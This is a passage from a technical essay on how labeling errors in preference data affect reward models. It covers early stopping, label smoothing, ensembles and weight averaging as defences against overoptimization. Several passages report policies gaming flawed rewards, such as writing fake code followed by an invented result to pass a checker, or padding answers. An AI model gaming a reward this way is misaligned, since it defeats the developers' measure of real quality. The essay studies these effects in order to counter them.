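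Khalaf and colleagues trained for five epochs and found declines, while Wu trained for one and found only a shrinking gain. Memorization could explain this difference, but so could the different reward models, gold standards and numbers of samples the two studies used.

### Flipping close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs by margin. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins removed nearly all of the signal, while flipping those with the largest margins left most of it intact. In the smaller model, flipping the small-margin pairs changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the large-margin pairs.

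This is surprising because close pairs provide little information about what people prefer, so flipping them should do little harm, while flipping the clearest pairs should teach the model the reverse of its most reliable patterns. Small margins could mark pairs that are hard for the model to rank even though people agree about them. That would make their labels more valuable, but it wouldn't explain why flipping the clearest pairs did so little damage.

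An earlier experiment in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) also gives some reason for caution. It compared three kinds of wrong labels. One kind was flipped at random, and the other two mostly affected pairs with similar gold scores. At the same overall error rate, all three did about the same harm.

### Does noise make length matter more?

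Wu found that reward models trained on noisier labels relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% of labels flipped and 0.29 with 30% flipped. Length accounted for about 3% of the variance in scores with the original labels and 8% with 30% flipped.

Wu also reports a correlation of 0.39 at 50% flips, but it isn't comparable with the 0.16 because it is a Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. The other figures are Pearson correlations, which also use the size of the scores. The Pearson correlation at 50% flips is 0.15, so the evidence for a growing reliance on length comes from the models with up to 30% flips.

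Random flips weaken every pattern in the labels, so they don't directly teach a reward model to prefer long responses. But length is easy to learn, while subtler signs of quality take more data, so after one epoch on noisy labels the model may have learned to prefer long responses and little else. When half the labels are flipped at random, they no longer favor long responses, and any remaining preference for length must come from the pretrained network or from chance.

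This explanation doesn't require memorization, and it has different implications for longer training. If noisy labels have so far kept a reward model from learning more than crude rules, more training could help and stopping sooner could make it worse. More training should do further harm if the model has instead memorized wrong labels.

### An earlier test with trained policies

Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how label noise affects trained policies. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses, and the researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels. They then trained a 770-million-parameter language model with DPO, which uses no separate reward model. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation.

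They counted how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to the original model's. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, the trained policy won more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels are completely random, it won less than half the time, so training had made the policy worse.

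Most of this pattern is consistent with a weak signal. A policy can learn from labels that are right only 55% of the time if it has many of them. The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should help if the policy has moved far from the original model to reach outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. It generally didn't help and sometimes hurt. More dropout, which slowed memorization in Arpit and colleagues' image networks, also harmed the policies.

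These results are only weak evidence against memorization as the main problem. A KL penalty doesn't help if the original model already produces the overrated response fairly often, and strong dropout can also prevent useful learning. The researchers also drew the comparisons from the original model's own responses. Such data cover the policy's likely outputs well, so fewer wrongly high rewards go uncorrected.

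### Separating memorization from bias and missing data

When a policy finds a bad response with a high score, that score could come from a memorized label, a bias that labelers share, or a lack of similar training examples. Changing the training should affect these errors differently depending on their cause.

| Source of the false high score | More epochs | New random seed, same data | One wrong label corrected | New comparisons from the same labelers |
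|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized label | grows in later epochs | remains on the original response | falls | usually disappears |
| Shared bias | appears early and remains | remains | hardly changes | remains |
| Missing data | no steady trend | varies | hardly changes | varies |

Longer training also makes reward models overconfident, so one should check whether a bad response rises in the ranking, not only whether its score rises.

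Training with different random seeds helps identify errors that come from missing data. If no comparison resembles a response, its score depends on accidents that change with the seed, such as the starting parameters of the output layer. A memorized label should raise the score of the training response it favors with any seed, although its effect on similar responses may vary. Khalaf and colleagues trained four proxies per dataset, so one could check whether all four gave high scores to the same bad responses.

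New data from the same labelers show whether the cause is a shared bias. Bai and colleagues ran this kind of test by comparing reward models trained on separate halves of the data.

Correcting a single label is the most direct test of memorization. Verhoeven and colleagues similarly compared reward models trained with and without a given pair, but they measured the effect on that pair's own ranking. A test for exploitation would measure the effect on the score of a response that a policy had found. Each version of the data would need several training runs, so that variation between seeds isn't mistaken for an effect of the label.

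### Tracing an error back to single comparisons

Retraining a reward model for every suspicious label would be far too expensive, but influence functions can estimate the result. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, adapted this older statistical method to reward models. They estimate how the loss on a validation set would change if one training comparison counted slightly more:

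influence of comparison i = −∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i.

Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the comparison's loss and ∇L_val is the gradient of the validation loss. H contains the second derivatives of the training loss and accounts for how much changing the model's parameters would raise the loss on the rest of the data. A positive value means giving the comparison more weight would raise the validation loss. For a large model, H is too big to compute, so the researchers approximate it and compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

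They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model for four epochs on 15,000 HH-RLHF comparisons. In one version, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favor flattery or agreement with the user. Influence scores detected the flipped labels more reliably than GPT-4o and several outlier-detection methods did. Among 100 comparisons that the method flagged in the unaltered data, human annotators judged 47 to be mislabeled. Like the earlier estimates for HH-RLHF, this figure depends heavily on what counts as a mistake.

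The flipped labels followed a rule, and each validation set favored the opposite of that rule. The experiment therefore shows that influence functions can find labels that contribute to a bias. Isolated labeling errors are harder to find this way, since a single wrong label may have little effect on any validation pair.

One could adapt the method to study exploitation by replacing the validation loss with the reward model's score for a response a policy has found. If the high score came from memorization, one or a few comparisons should account for much of it. If it came from a shared bias, the influence should be spread over thousands of comparisons. If it came from missing data, no comparison should matter much. The formula assumes small changes and a training loss with a single well-defined minimum. Large networks don't have such a minimum, so one would still need to confirm the most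 important cases by retraining.

### Policies that learn from corrupted rewards

Research on reasoning gives some evidence that policies can tolerate many wrong rewards. Most of it uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and there is no reward model. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. For a random 40% of the problems, they rewarded wrong answers and gave nothing for right ones. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 5% to a peak of 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. Training collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 50% of the problems.

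The policy tolerated the corrupted rewards partly because it could already do much of the mathematics. When Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded only phrases such as "First I need to", accuracy reached 70%. It later fell because the policy overoptimized this crude rule, reasoning for so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. A Llama model with weaker reasoning ability tolerated corrupted rewards much less well.

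In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between models. They replaced correct answers with the policy's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers corrupted, but Llama models got worse at 50% and above. Llama's training reward was nearly the same at every level of corruption, which suggests that it memorized wrong answers about as easily as right ones, and that a policy can memorize errors even without a reward model.

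*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the idea that label quality hardly matters. Zhu and Kang checked a dataset that earlier research had treated as 100% wrong and found that at least 16% of its answers were correct. After they removed these, a Qwen model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9% lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Accuracy fell slightly even when only 10% of the training answers were wrong.

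They also studied human errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They corrected 372 faulty examples in a sample of 600. Models trained on the original sample were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one. These findings are consistent with those of Rahman and colleagues, since a policy can keep most of its improvement and still do worse than it would with correct labels.

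### Why a fixed error can do more harm than fresh noise

If a checker flips each reward independently with probability 0.4, a correct answer receives 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4. The difference is smaller than with accurate rewards, but correct answers still receive more, so the noise mainly slows learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes this situation mathematically. According to the summary in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), perfect learning remains possible as long as the checker rewards correct answers more often than wrong ones.

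A reward model that overrates a response gives it the same high score every time, so the error doesn't average out over repeated scoring.

Egashira and colleagues compared random and consistent checker errors on arithmetic problems. A small Qwen model trained with an accurate checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker accepted a random half of wrong answers, the model reached 82.2%. But when the checker accepted every response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write what looked like computer code, followed by an invented result.

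The researchers then made the "python" error less consistent. When it applied 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the error and learned almost normally, probably because a trick that works half the time eventually yields less reward than a correct answer.

The damage also depended on how common the rewarded pattern was and whether it correlated with good answers. Before training, the phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses and correlated with worse answers. Rewarding it reduced final accuracy to 2%, because the policy repeated the prompt instead of solving the problem. The phrase "let me verify" also correlated with worse answers but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. Rewarding it did almost no harm, and final accuracy was 89%.

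A memorized error probably affects a much smaller share of responses than either phrase did, so a policy might never learn to exploit it. But in these experiments, an error could not receive a higher reward than a correct answer. A reward model can score a bad response above every good one, and in the earlier example with three responses, this was enough to make a response with an initial probability of 0.1% dominant.

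The effect of reward errors on a policy also depends on whether they are consistent across prompts. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, all answers to an affected problem got the wrong reward, yet the policy still learned. The errors had nothing in common across problems, and the policy had little chance to memorize them because it saw at most about 19,000 of the 57,000 problems in the 150 steps shown. Isolated errors in a reward model should likewise push a policy in unrelated directions and partly cancel out, unless the policy trains on the same prompts many times. Best-of-n chooses an answer separately for each prompt, so the errors don't cancel out. Memorized errors may therefore do more harm in best-of-n, which both Wu and Khalaf and colleagues used, than in reinforcement learning.

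Lv and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning against reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate on held-out comparisons. On 200 test questions, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the 85% model to the one trained with the 75% model by a net margin of only 4%. The policy trained with the 65% model was clearly worse. These reward models made fixed errors, and a moderate number of them did little harm to the policy. But the less accurate models came from earlier points in the same training run, so many of their errors probably came from too little training rather than memorized labels.

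## Stopping reward model training early

If a reward model learns shared patterns before it memorizes individual labeling errors, a developer can stop training in between to keep the patterns and avoid many of the errors. This takes no extra computation and no list of wrong labels. But a correct preference about an uncommon subject can take nearly as long to learn as an error, so a model stopped early also misses some correct labels. The developer must also choose the stopping point with validation data that contain the same kinds of errors.

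### A guarantee for clustered data

In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved that early stopping can completely cancel the effect of wrong labels under certain conditions. Their training examples form small clusters of similar size on a sphere, and the points in each cluster share a true label. An adversary may change some of the labels in each cluster, up to a quarter if the labels are +1 and −1. The network has one hidden layer and starts from random parameters, and gradient descent minimizes its squared error.

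The network predicts the true label of every point in every cluster, including the mislabeled training points, after a number of steps that grows roughly with the number of clusters and doesn't depend on the number of examples. Roughly speaking, the network first fits the average label of each cluster. If a quarter of the labels in a +1 cluster are wrong, the average is 0.5, which is still closer to +1 than to −1.

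The proof relies on gradient descent reducing some errors faster than others. Changing the parameters in some directions moves the predictions for a whole cluster together, while changing them in other directions affects only a few points. The strength of each direction is its singular value, and gradient descent reduces the error along that direction at a rate proportional to the square of that value. If a step removes half of the error along the strongest direction, it removes only 0.5% along a direction a tenth as strong. After ten steps, 0.1% of the first error remains, compared with 95% of the second. The errors from correct labels mostly shrink quickly, while those from scattered wrong labels shrink slowly. When Li and colleagues examined a network on 10,000 photographs of airplanes and automobiles, only 10 to 20 of its singular values were larger than a tenth of the biggest.

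A second theorem shows how far a network's parameters must move from their starting values to fit a wrong label. If two nearly identical inputs have different labels, the parameters must move a long way to separate them, and halving the distance between the inputs doubles the required movement. Li and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing distance from the starting parameters as another way to get the benefit of early stopping.

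They trained a network with 4.8 million parameters to recognize handwritten digits after replacing half of the training labels with random ones. With early stopping, it gave the true label for nearly 100% of the training images. After 200 epochs it had fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly, and its accuracy on new images had dropped.

The theorem's conditions are far from those of a reward model, which has many layers, starts from a pretrained language model and minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss. The clusters must also be extremely tight. All else being equal, going from 10 clusters to 1,000 shrinks the allowed radius by a factor of 10,000. The limit on errors within each cluster matters most here. A bias that mislabels most comparisons of one type exceeds this limit, and so does a single wrong label on a type that occurs only once.

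### What one gradient step learns

Full training on the three-response bandit could push the score of a rarely compared response to infinity. *Iterative Data Smoothing* proves that a single gradient step has a very different effect.

All scores start out equal, so every comparison has a margin of zero and pulls with the same force of 0.5. It raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. After one step on the whole dataset, the gap between any two responses a and b is therefore

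r(a) − r(b) = α · [net wins of a − net wins of b],

where net wins are wins minus losses and α is the step size, with constant factors absorbed into it.

In that bandit, response 1 is truly better than the other two by 1 point. Suppose it wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with response 2, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and loses its only comparison with response 3.

| Response | Wins | Losses | Net wins |
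|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 731 | 270 | 461 |
| 2 | 269 | 731 | −462 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Response 1 still ranks first by a wide margin. If we choose α so that the gap between responses 1 and 2 is the correct 1 point, response 3 ends up about half a point below response 1. Response 3 would need to beat response 1 in 232 comparisons to overtake it.

Now suppose that the lone comparison was right and response 3 is the best of the three. The table is the same, so the reward model still ranks response 1 first, and a policy trained on its scores won't learn to give the better answer. Full training would have ranked response 3 first. One gradient step gives little weight to any lone label, correct or not, which is the only reason it protects against a wrong one.

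Counting net wins also favors responses that appear often. A response that wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons has 100 net wins, while one that wins all 50 of its comparisons has 50. The researchers acknowledge that a reward model can still be far from the true rewards after one step.

The theorem is meant to explain why training for one or two epochs works well, but one epoch contains many updates, about 780 for 100,000 comparisons in batches of 128. By the later batches the model has learned the common patterns, so a label that contradicts them has a gradient weight well above 0.5. However, each label still contributes to only one update per epoch. A neural network also shares parameters between responses, so similar comparisons can reinforce a correct label on a rare response.

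### Choosing a stopping point with noisy labels

To stop training early, developers usually set aside some comparisons as validation data and measure the reward model's accuracy on them at regular intervals. They end training when accuracy has not improved for a set number of checks, and keep the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the highest accuracy. The validation labels normally come from the same labelers as the training labels, so some of them are also wrong.

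Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show that this often doesn't matter. If each validation label has the same probability e of being flipped, then

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy.

A correct prediction matches the recorded label with probability 1 − e, and a wrong prediction matches it with probability e. Adding the two cases gives the formula. At 25% noise, a reward model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 65%, and a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 78% scores 64%. Both measured accuracies are too low, but the better checkpoint still scores higher as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

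Label errors shrink the measured difference in accuracy between two checkpoints to 1 − 2e times its true size, which is half in this example. Random error falls with the square root of the number of validation pairs, so the developer needs about four times as many pairs to detect the same improvement. If two checkpoints disagree on a tenth of 1,000 validation pairs, chance shifts the difference in their measured accuracy by about one percentage point, which is as large as the measured difference between the 80% and 78% models. Carefully relabeling 2,000 validation pairs could therefore be as useful as collecting 8,000 noisy ones.

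The formula applies to accuracy, not loss. Reversing a label turns a margin of m into −m and raises the Bradley-Terry loss by m, so the measured loss equals the true loss plus e times the average margin in favor of the better response. If two checkpoints rank every pair correctly, one with margins of 1 and the other with margins of 3, their losses on correct labels are 0.31 and 0.05. At 25% noise, their measured losses are 0.56 and 0.80, so the order reverses. Stopping at the lowest validation loss therefore tends to select a less confident model, which hasn't necessarily memorized fewer errors.

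Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that noisy validation data are also reliable when the error rate depends on the true class. For comparisons, the class is whether the first or the second response is better. Developers can randomize the order, so this result adds little unless labelers favor one position.

Labeling errors that depend on the content of the responses are a more serious problem. Suppose the worse response is longer and more polished in a fifth of the validation pairs. Labelers choose it in 70% of those pairs and make no mistakes on the others. Checkpoint A ranks 80% of both kinds of pairs correctly. Checkpoint B also ranks 80% of the ordinary pairs correctly, but it has learned to score polished responses higher, so it ranks only 20% of the misleading pairs correctly.

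| Checkpoint | True accuracy | Measured accuracy, ordinary pairs | Measured accuracy, misleading pairs | Measured accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 38% | 72% |
| B | 68% | 80% | 62% | 76% |

The worse checkpoint scores higher on the validation set. Toner and Storkey exclude such cases by assuming that the correct label is still the most common one for every kind of input. This assumption doesn't guarantee the right ranking if some kinds of pairs have more errors than others, because the noisier kinds then count for less. Noisy validation still worked well for several kinds of uneven noise in their experiments on standard image datasets.

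Validation accuracy is also barely affected by errors on rare responses with very high scores, even when all the labels are correct. In the earlier example, the overrated responses that won most rounds of best-of-1,000 sampling lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and 25% noise in the validation labels would halve that drop. To catch these errors, a developer would have to sample many responses and have people judge the highest-scoring ones.

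Published results can make early stopping look easier than it is. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that most studies report either the best test accuracy at any epoch or the average over the last few epochs. Identifying the best epoch requires a clean test set, so the benchmark also reports test accuracy at the epoch chosen using noisy validation data.

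### Stopping without validation data

Setting aside validation data leaves less for training. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) propose Label Wave, a method that uses only the training set. After each epoch, it counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. The count falls while the network learns useful patterns and rises when the network starts to fit wrong labels, because fitting them also disturbs its predictions on correctly labeled examples. Label Wave smooths the count with a moving average and stops training at the first low point.

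With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, the method selected a network with 81.6% test accuracy, compared with 81.8% at the best epoch. Ordinary validation reached 80.3% when it used 5% of the data and 78.9% when it used 20%. The method's advantage came partly from having more training data. Across many other datasets, networks and noise levels, the network it selected was within one percentage point of the best.

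Nearly all of these tests used image classifiers trained for many epochs. Label Wave would have almost nothing to compare in a reward model trained for only one or two. One could instead check a fixed sample of comparisons every few hundred updates and count how many the model now ranks differently. However, near ties would often change for harmless reasons. The method also doesn't work when very few labels are wrong, because the count may never rise. This may be true of reward models if only several percent of the labels in ordinary preference data are outright mistakes.

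Another approach is to stop training on some examples before others. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Early Stopping*, drop an example once its loss has settled. For losses L₁, L₂ and L₃ in three consecutive epochs, they calculate

L₃ − 2L₂ + L₁,

and skip the example while this number is close to zero. Losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.2, so training on that example continues. Losses of 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09 give 0, so it stops. If the loss starts to move again, the example returns.

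This method is meant to save computation, and on clean image data it skipped 10% to 50% of the training work without lowering accuracy. It did not protect against wrong labels. With 20% or 40% label noise in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it hadn't dropped any examples by the time test accuracy peaked, so the results were identical to those of ordinary training.

The best stopping point varied widely in the same experiments. On CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped labels, accuracy peaked at epoch 21 with 20% noise and at epoch 13 with 40%. On CIFAR-100 with 10% noise, it peaked at epoch 190 of 200. Accuracy had risen, fallen, then risen again to a higher level, a pattern called double descent. A developer who stopped at the first decline would have missed the better network. These networks started from random parameters, and it is unclear whether a pretrained reward model would ever show a second rise.

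### How many epochs developers use

Training for a single epoch became the standard advice after InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when trained for longer, but practice has always varied. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias in RLHF, trained its reward models until validation accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. Continuing to five epochs didn't significantly reduce accuracy.

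Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) questioned the convention in *RewardBench 2*. They trained reward models for one, two and three epochs and found that more than one epoch can help. They measured this on their own benchmark, in which a reward model must usually pick the one correct response out of four. People or programs checked the labels in much of the benchmark, so its results don't depend on noise in the training labels the way an ordinary validation set's do.

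This is good evidence that a second epoch doesn't always reduce accuracy, but the reward model may still have memorized more errors, since it can learn more about common patterns and store more wrong labels at the same time. The benchmark scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, however, Malik and colleagues warn against simply choosing the highest-scoring reward model, because policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different model family.

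Recent papers train reward models for one or two epochs. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, used LoRA to train 2-billion-parameter reward models for two epochs, but trained all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model for only one. This difference makes sense if LoRA slows memorization, as the studies cited by Verhoeven and colleagues suggest. *ToolRM* (2025) also used one epoch, but it trained its reward models by reinforcement learning, so its choice is weak evidence about overfitting with the Bradley-Terry loss.

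The number of epochs is a crude measure of how much a reward model has trained on each label. A higher learning rate makes each update larger. One epoch on Cohere's 4 million comparisons also involves far more updates than five epochs on 15,000, although the model sees each comparison only once. A sensible default is to train for one epoch, save several checkpoints, and continue into a second only if accuracy on carefully checked comparisons is still rising.

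Stopping too soon can also produce a weak policy, as happened with Lv and colleagues' least accurate checkpoint. No one seems to have run the most informative test, which is to flip some labels, save the reward model at several points over the first few epochs and optimize a policy against each saved version. If memorization is the main problem, the later reward models should produce worse policies even where their accuracy is no lower.

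### Smoothing the labels instead of stopping

*Iterative Data Smoothing* also proposes an alternative that lets training continue for many epochs. The method changes the labels as the model learns. Every comparison starts with a label y of 1, meaning complete certainty that the recorded winner is better. After each epoch, the label moves toward the reward model's own prediction:

new y = (1 − β) · y + β · σ(margin).

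The next epoch trains on the new labels. The loss for each comparison becomes y times the usual loss plus 1 − y times the loss with the two responses swapped. In the language model experiments, β was 0.7, so the original label's weight fell to 30% after one epoch and 9% after two.

In this example, the reward model assigns a different probability to the recorded label of each of four comparisons after the first epoch. For simplicity, we assume these probabilities stay the same in the second epoch.

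| Comparison | Model's probability for the recorded label | Label after epoch 1 | Label after epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label that fits a common pattern | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Wrong label the model has not memorized | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Label on an unfamiliar kind of response | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Wrong label the model has already memorized | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The method effectively reverses a wrong label that the model hasn't memorized, so further training no longer pushes the model to memorize it. The label on an unfamiliar response moves toward 0.5, whether or not it was right. The bandit has the same drawback after one gradient step. A wrong label that the model has memorized barely changes. The method therefore depends on the model learning mostly from correct labels in the first epoch, as early stopping does. It also can't remove a bias that labelers share, because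 the model's predictions will contain that bias.

In the paper's theory, the scores of two responses change faster the more often the two appear together, while all labels change at a speed set by β. For frequent comparisons, the scores should therefore approach the true gap before the labels change much, while for rare ones the labels should fade before the scores move far. The proof for frequent comparisons requires the labels to change very little over the whole training run, and a β of 0.7 clearly breaks that condition. The evidence for using the method on language models is therefore experimental.

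Smoothing the labels doesn't remove the need to stop training early, either. In the bandit, the scores and labels stop changing only when all responses have equal scores, so endless training would erase everything the model had learned. The researchers designed a second version without this flaw, but it performed worse in practice and also overfitted. At the end of each epoch in the language model experiments, they restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is a form of early stopping.

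The experiments tested smoothing on prompts and responses from HH-RLHF. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold standard and labeled each pair by sampling from Bradley-Terry probabilities. The proxy reward models had 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With ordinary training, all three began to overfit after one or two epochs. With smoothing, their loss on new comparisons kept falling until it leveled off, and the larger models improved more after the first epoch.

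The researchers then trained a policy with 125 million parameters against the best checkpoint from each method. The gold score began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with the smoothed ones. The ordinary checkpoints were the ones with the lowest validation loss, so the usual form of early stopping had not prevented overoptimization.

The experiment doesn't show that memorized labels caused the decline, since overoptimization also occurs with error-free labels. The KL penalty was also very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, which left the policy largely free to exploit any kind of error. A second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, suggests that reward models with similar validation results can produce policies with different gold scores. In that experiment, ordinary training barely reduced the reward models' accuracy on new pairs, and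 the two methods differed only slightly in loss and accuracy. The policies trained with the smoothed reward models still earned significantly higher gold scores.

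## Ensembles and weight averaging

Early stopping limits how much a single reward model memorizes. A developer can also train several reward models and combine them into an ensemble, hoping that when one model overrates a response, the others will not. This works well for errors that differ between models, but models trained on the same comparisons may all memorize the same wrong labels.

### Three ways to combine scores

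Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining the scores r₁, …, r_k that k reward models give to a response:

- mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k,
- worst case = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k,
- variance-penalized score = mean − λ · variance.

The variance is the average squared difference between the models' scores and their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This example uses five models and a λ of 0.5.

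| Response | Scores from the five models | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.68 |
| Bad answer that all five overrate | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |
| Excellent but unusual answer | 4.0, 0, 3.0, 0.5, 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.85 |

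If one model's error is large enough, the mean still ranks the bad answer above the good one. The worst-case and variance-penalized scores reject the bad answer, but they also reject the excellent answer because the models disagree about it. No rule helps when all five models make the same mistake.

The worst-case rule needs scores on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set one, so one model may score every response to a prompt five points lower than the others. The minimum would then always come from that model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. The mean doesn't have this problem, because a constant shift doesn't change the ranking of responses to the same prompt.

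### Five models trained on the same flipped labels

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers either kept the labels or flipped 25% of them. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data for five epochs. The five differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting parameters of the output layer and the order of the comparisons. Most proxies had 44 million parameters.

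The researchers used best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With correct labels, they found overoptimization hard to observe even at the largest n. With 25% of labels flipped, the gold score eventually fell when they selected responses by the mean, but not when they used either conservative rule. At the largest n, the ensembles beat the average single model's gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with flipped ones.

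The conservative rules did little better than the mean in best-of-n. With flipped labels, responses selected by the mean beat those selected by single models 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the worst case and 58.2% for the variance penalty. The differences were larger in reinforcement learning. With proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, the policy trained on the mean beat the single-model policies 56% of the time, compared with 63% for the policy trained on the variance-penalized score.

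Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality, even with flipped labels. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which clearly limited how much the policy improved. The ensembles' advantage persisted with 35% of the labels flipped, and four models worked about as well as five.

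These results show that a conservative ensemble can protect a policy when many labels are wrong, but not that it removed memorized errors, because the flipped labels also weakened the training signal. Some of the exploited errors also look like crude rules. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained against a single model named the right one, then kept repeating that it was a major hub. Coste and colleagues think the reward model had learned to favor long answers regardless of content.

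The paper's appendix plots validation loss over the five epochs only for reward models trained on correct labels, so the curves can't show whether the models memorized flipped labels. They suggest that validation loss is a poor predictor of exploitation, because best-of-n sampling didn't overoptimize the model with the highest loss but did overoptimize some with lower losses.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

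With 25% of the 46,000 labels flipped, all five models trained on the same 11,500 wrong labels, and each model went through them five times. A different seed changes when a model trains on a given wrong label, but the model still trains on all of them.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study the policy that maximizes the average score of n independently trained reward models under a KL penalty. They prove that as n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy optimized against r̄, the average score over all the training runs the developer could have done. The bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so going from five models to 20 halves the bound. If r̄ equals the true reward, the policy approaches the best one possible under the penalty.

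The errors that remain in the mean reward r̄ depend on what varies between training runs. If only the seed varies, the effect of a wrong label that nearly every run memorizes remains at almost full strength. If each run used fresh comparisons, isolated labeling errors would mostly average out, but shared labeling biases would remain.

A developer can't use the theorem to work out how many models are enough, because its bound includes a factor that can be as large as exp(2m/β)/β, where m is the largest possible absolute value of a score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. For scores between −3 and 3, this is about 400 at β = 1 and about 100 billion at β = 0.25.

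### Averaging parameters instead of scores

In weight averaging, a developer trains several reward models, averages each parameter across them and uses the result as a single model. An ensemble of six models scores every response six times, while a weight-averaged model scores it once.

Averaging the parameters of unrelated neural networks usually produces a useless network. Averaging works here because all the models start from the same pretrained language model, and fine-tuning doesn't change their parameters very much. *WARM* averaged the parameters of two such reward models and found that, on new comparisons, the resulting model was at least as accurate as the two models were on average.

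The models still need to differ for averaging to help, so the researchers varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate. They also started some runs from different checkpoints of the language model's earlier fine-tuning on good summaries.

Their experiment with 25% swapped labels, the source of the earlier memorization estimate, also compared two ways of combining a pair of reward models. Averaging the models' parameters reduced agreement with the swapped labels by only a few percentage points, and averaging their scores did not reduce it. Memorization had raised agreement by about 24 points, so even a six-point drop would undo only a quarter of that increase.

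Weight averaging also slightly reduced agreement with correct training labels, as expected if it suppresses memorization in general. On comparisons of summaries written by other language models, the weight-averaged model was more accurate than the averaged scores by less than one percentage point.

The reward models in this experiment trained for 10,000 updates on batches of 128, or 1.28 million examples. The dataset covered about 123,000 posts, so if each post supplied one comparison, training lasted more than ten epochs. The share of swapped labels the models memorized ranged from about a third to more than half across runs with different settings. Training settings may therefore matter more than the method of combining two models.

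### Why weight averaging suppresses unusual details

*WARM* explains the difference with a simplified two-part network. One part detects features of the text, and the other gives each feature a weight in the score. Suppose one of two models has memorized a wrong label through an odd phrase, and the other ignores the phrase.

If only one of two reward models uses a phrase, averaging their scores halves the phrase's effect. Averaging their parameters halves both the strength with which the model detects the phrase and the weight of that detection in the score, so only a quarter of the effect remains. A feature that both models use keeps its full effect under either method.

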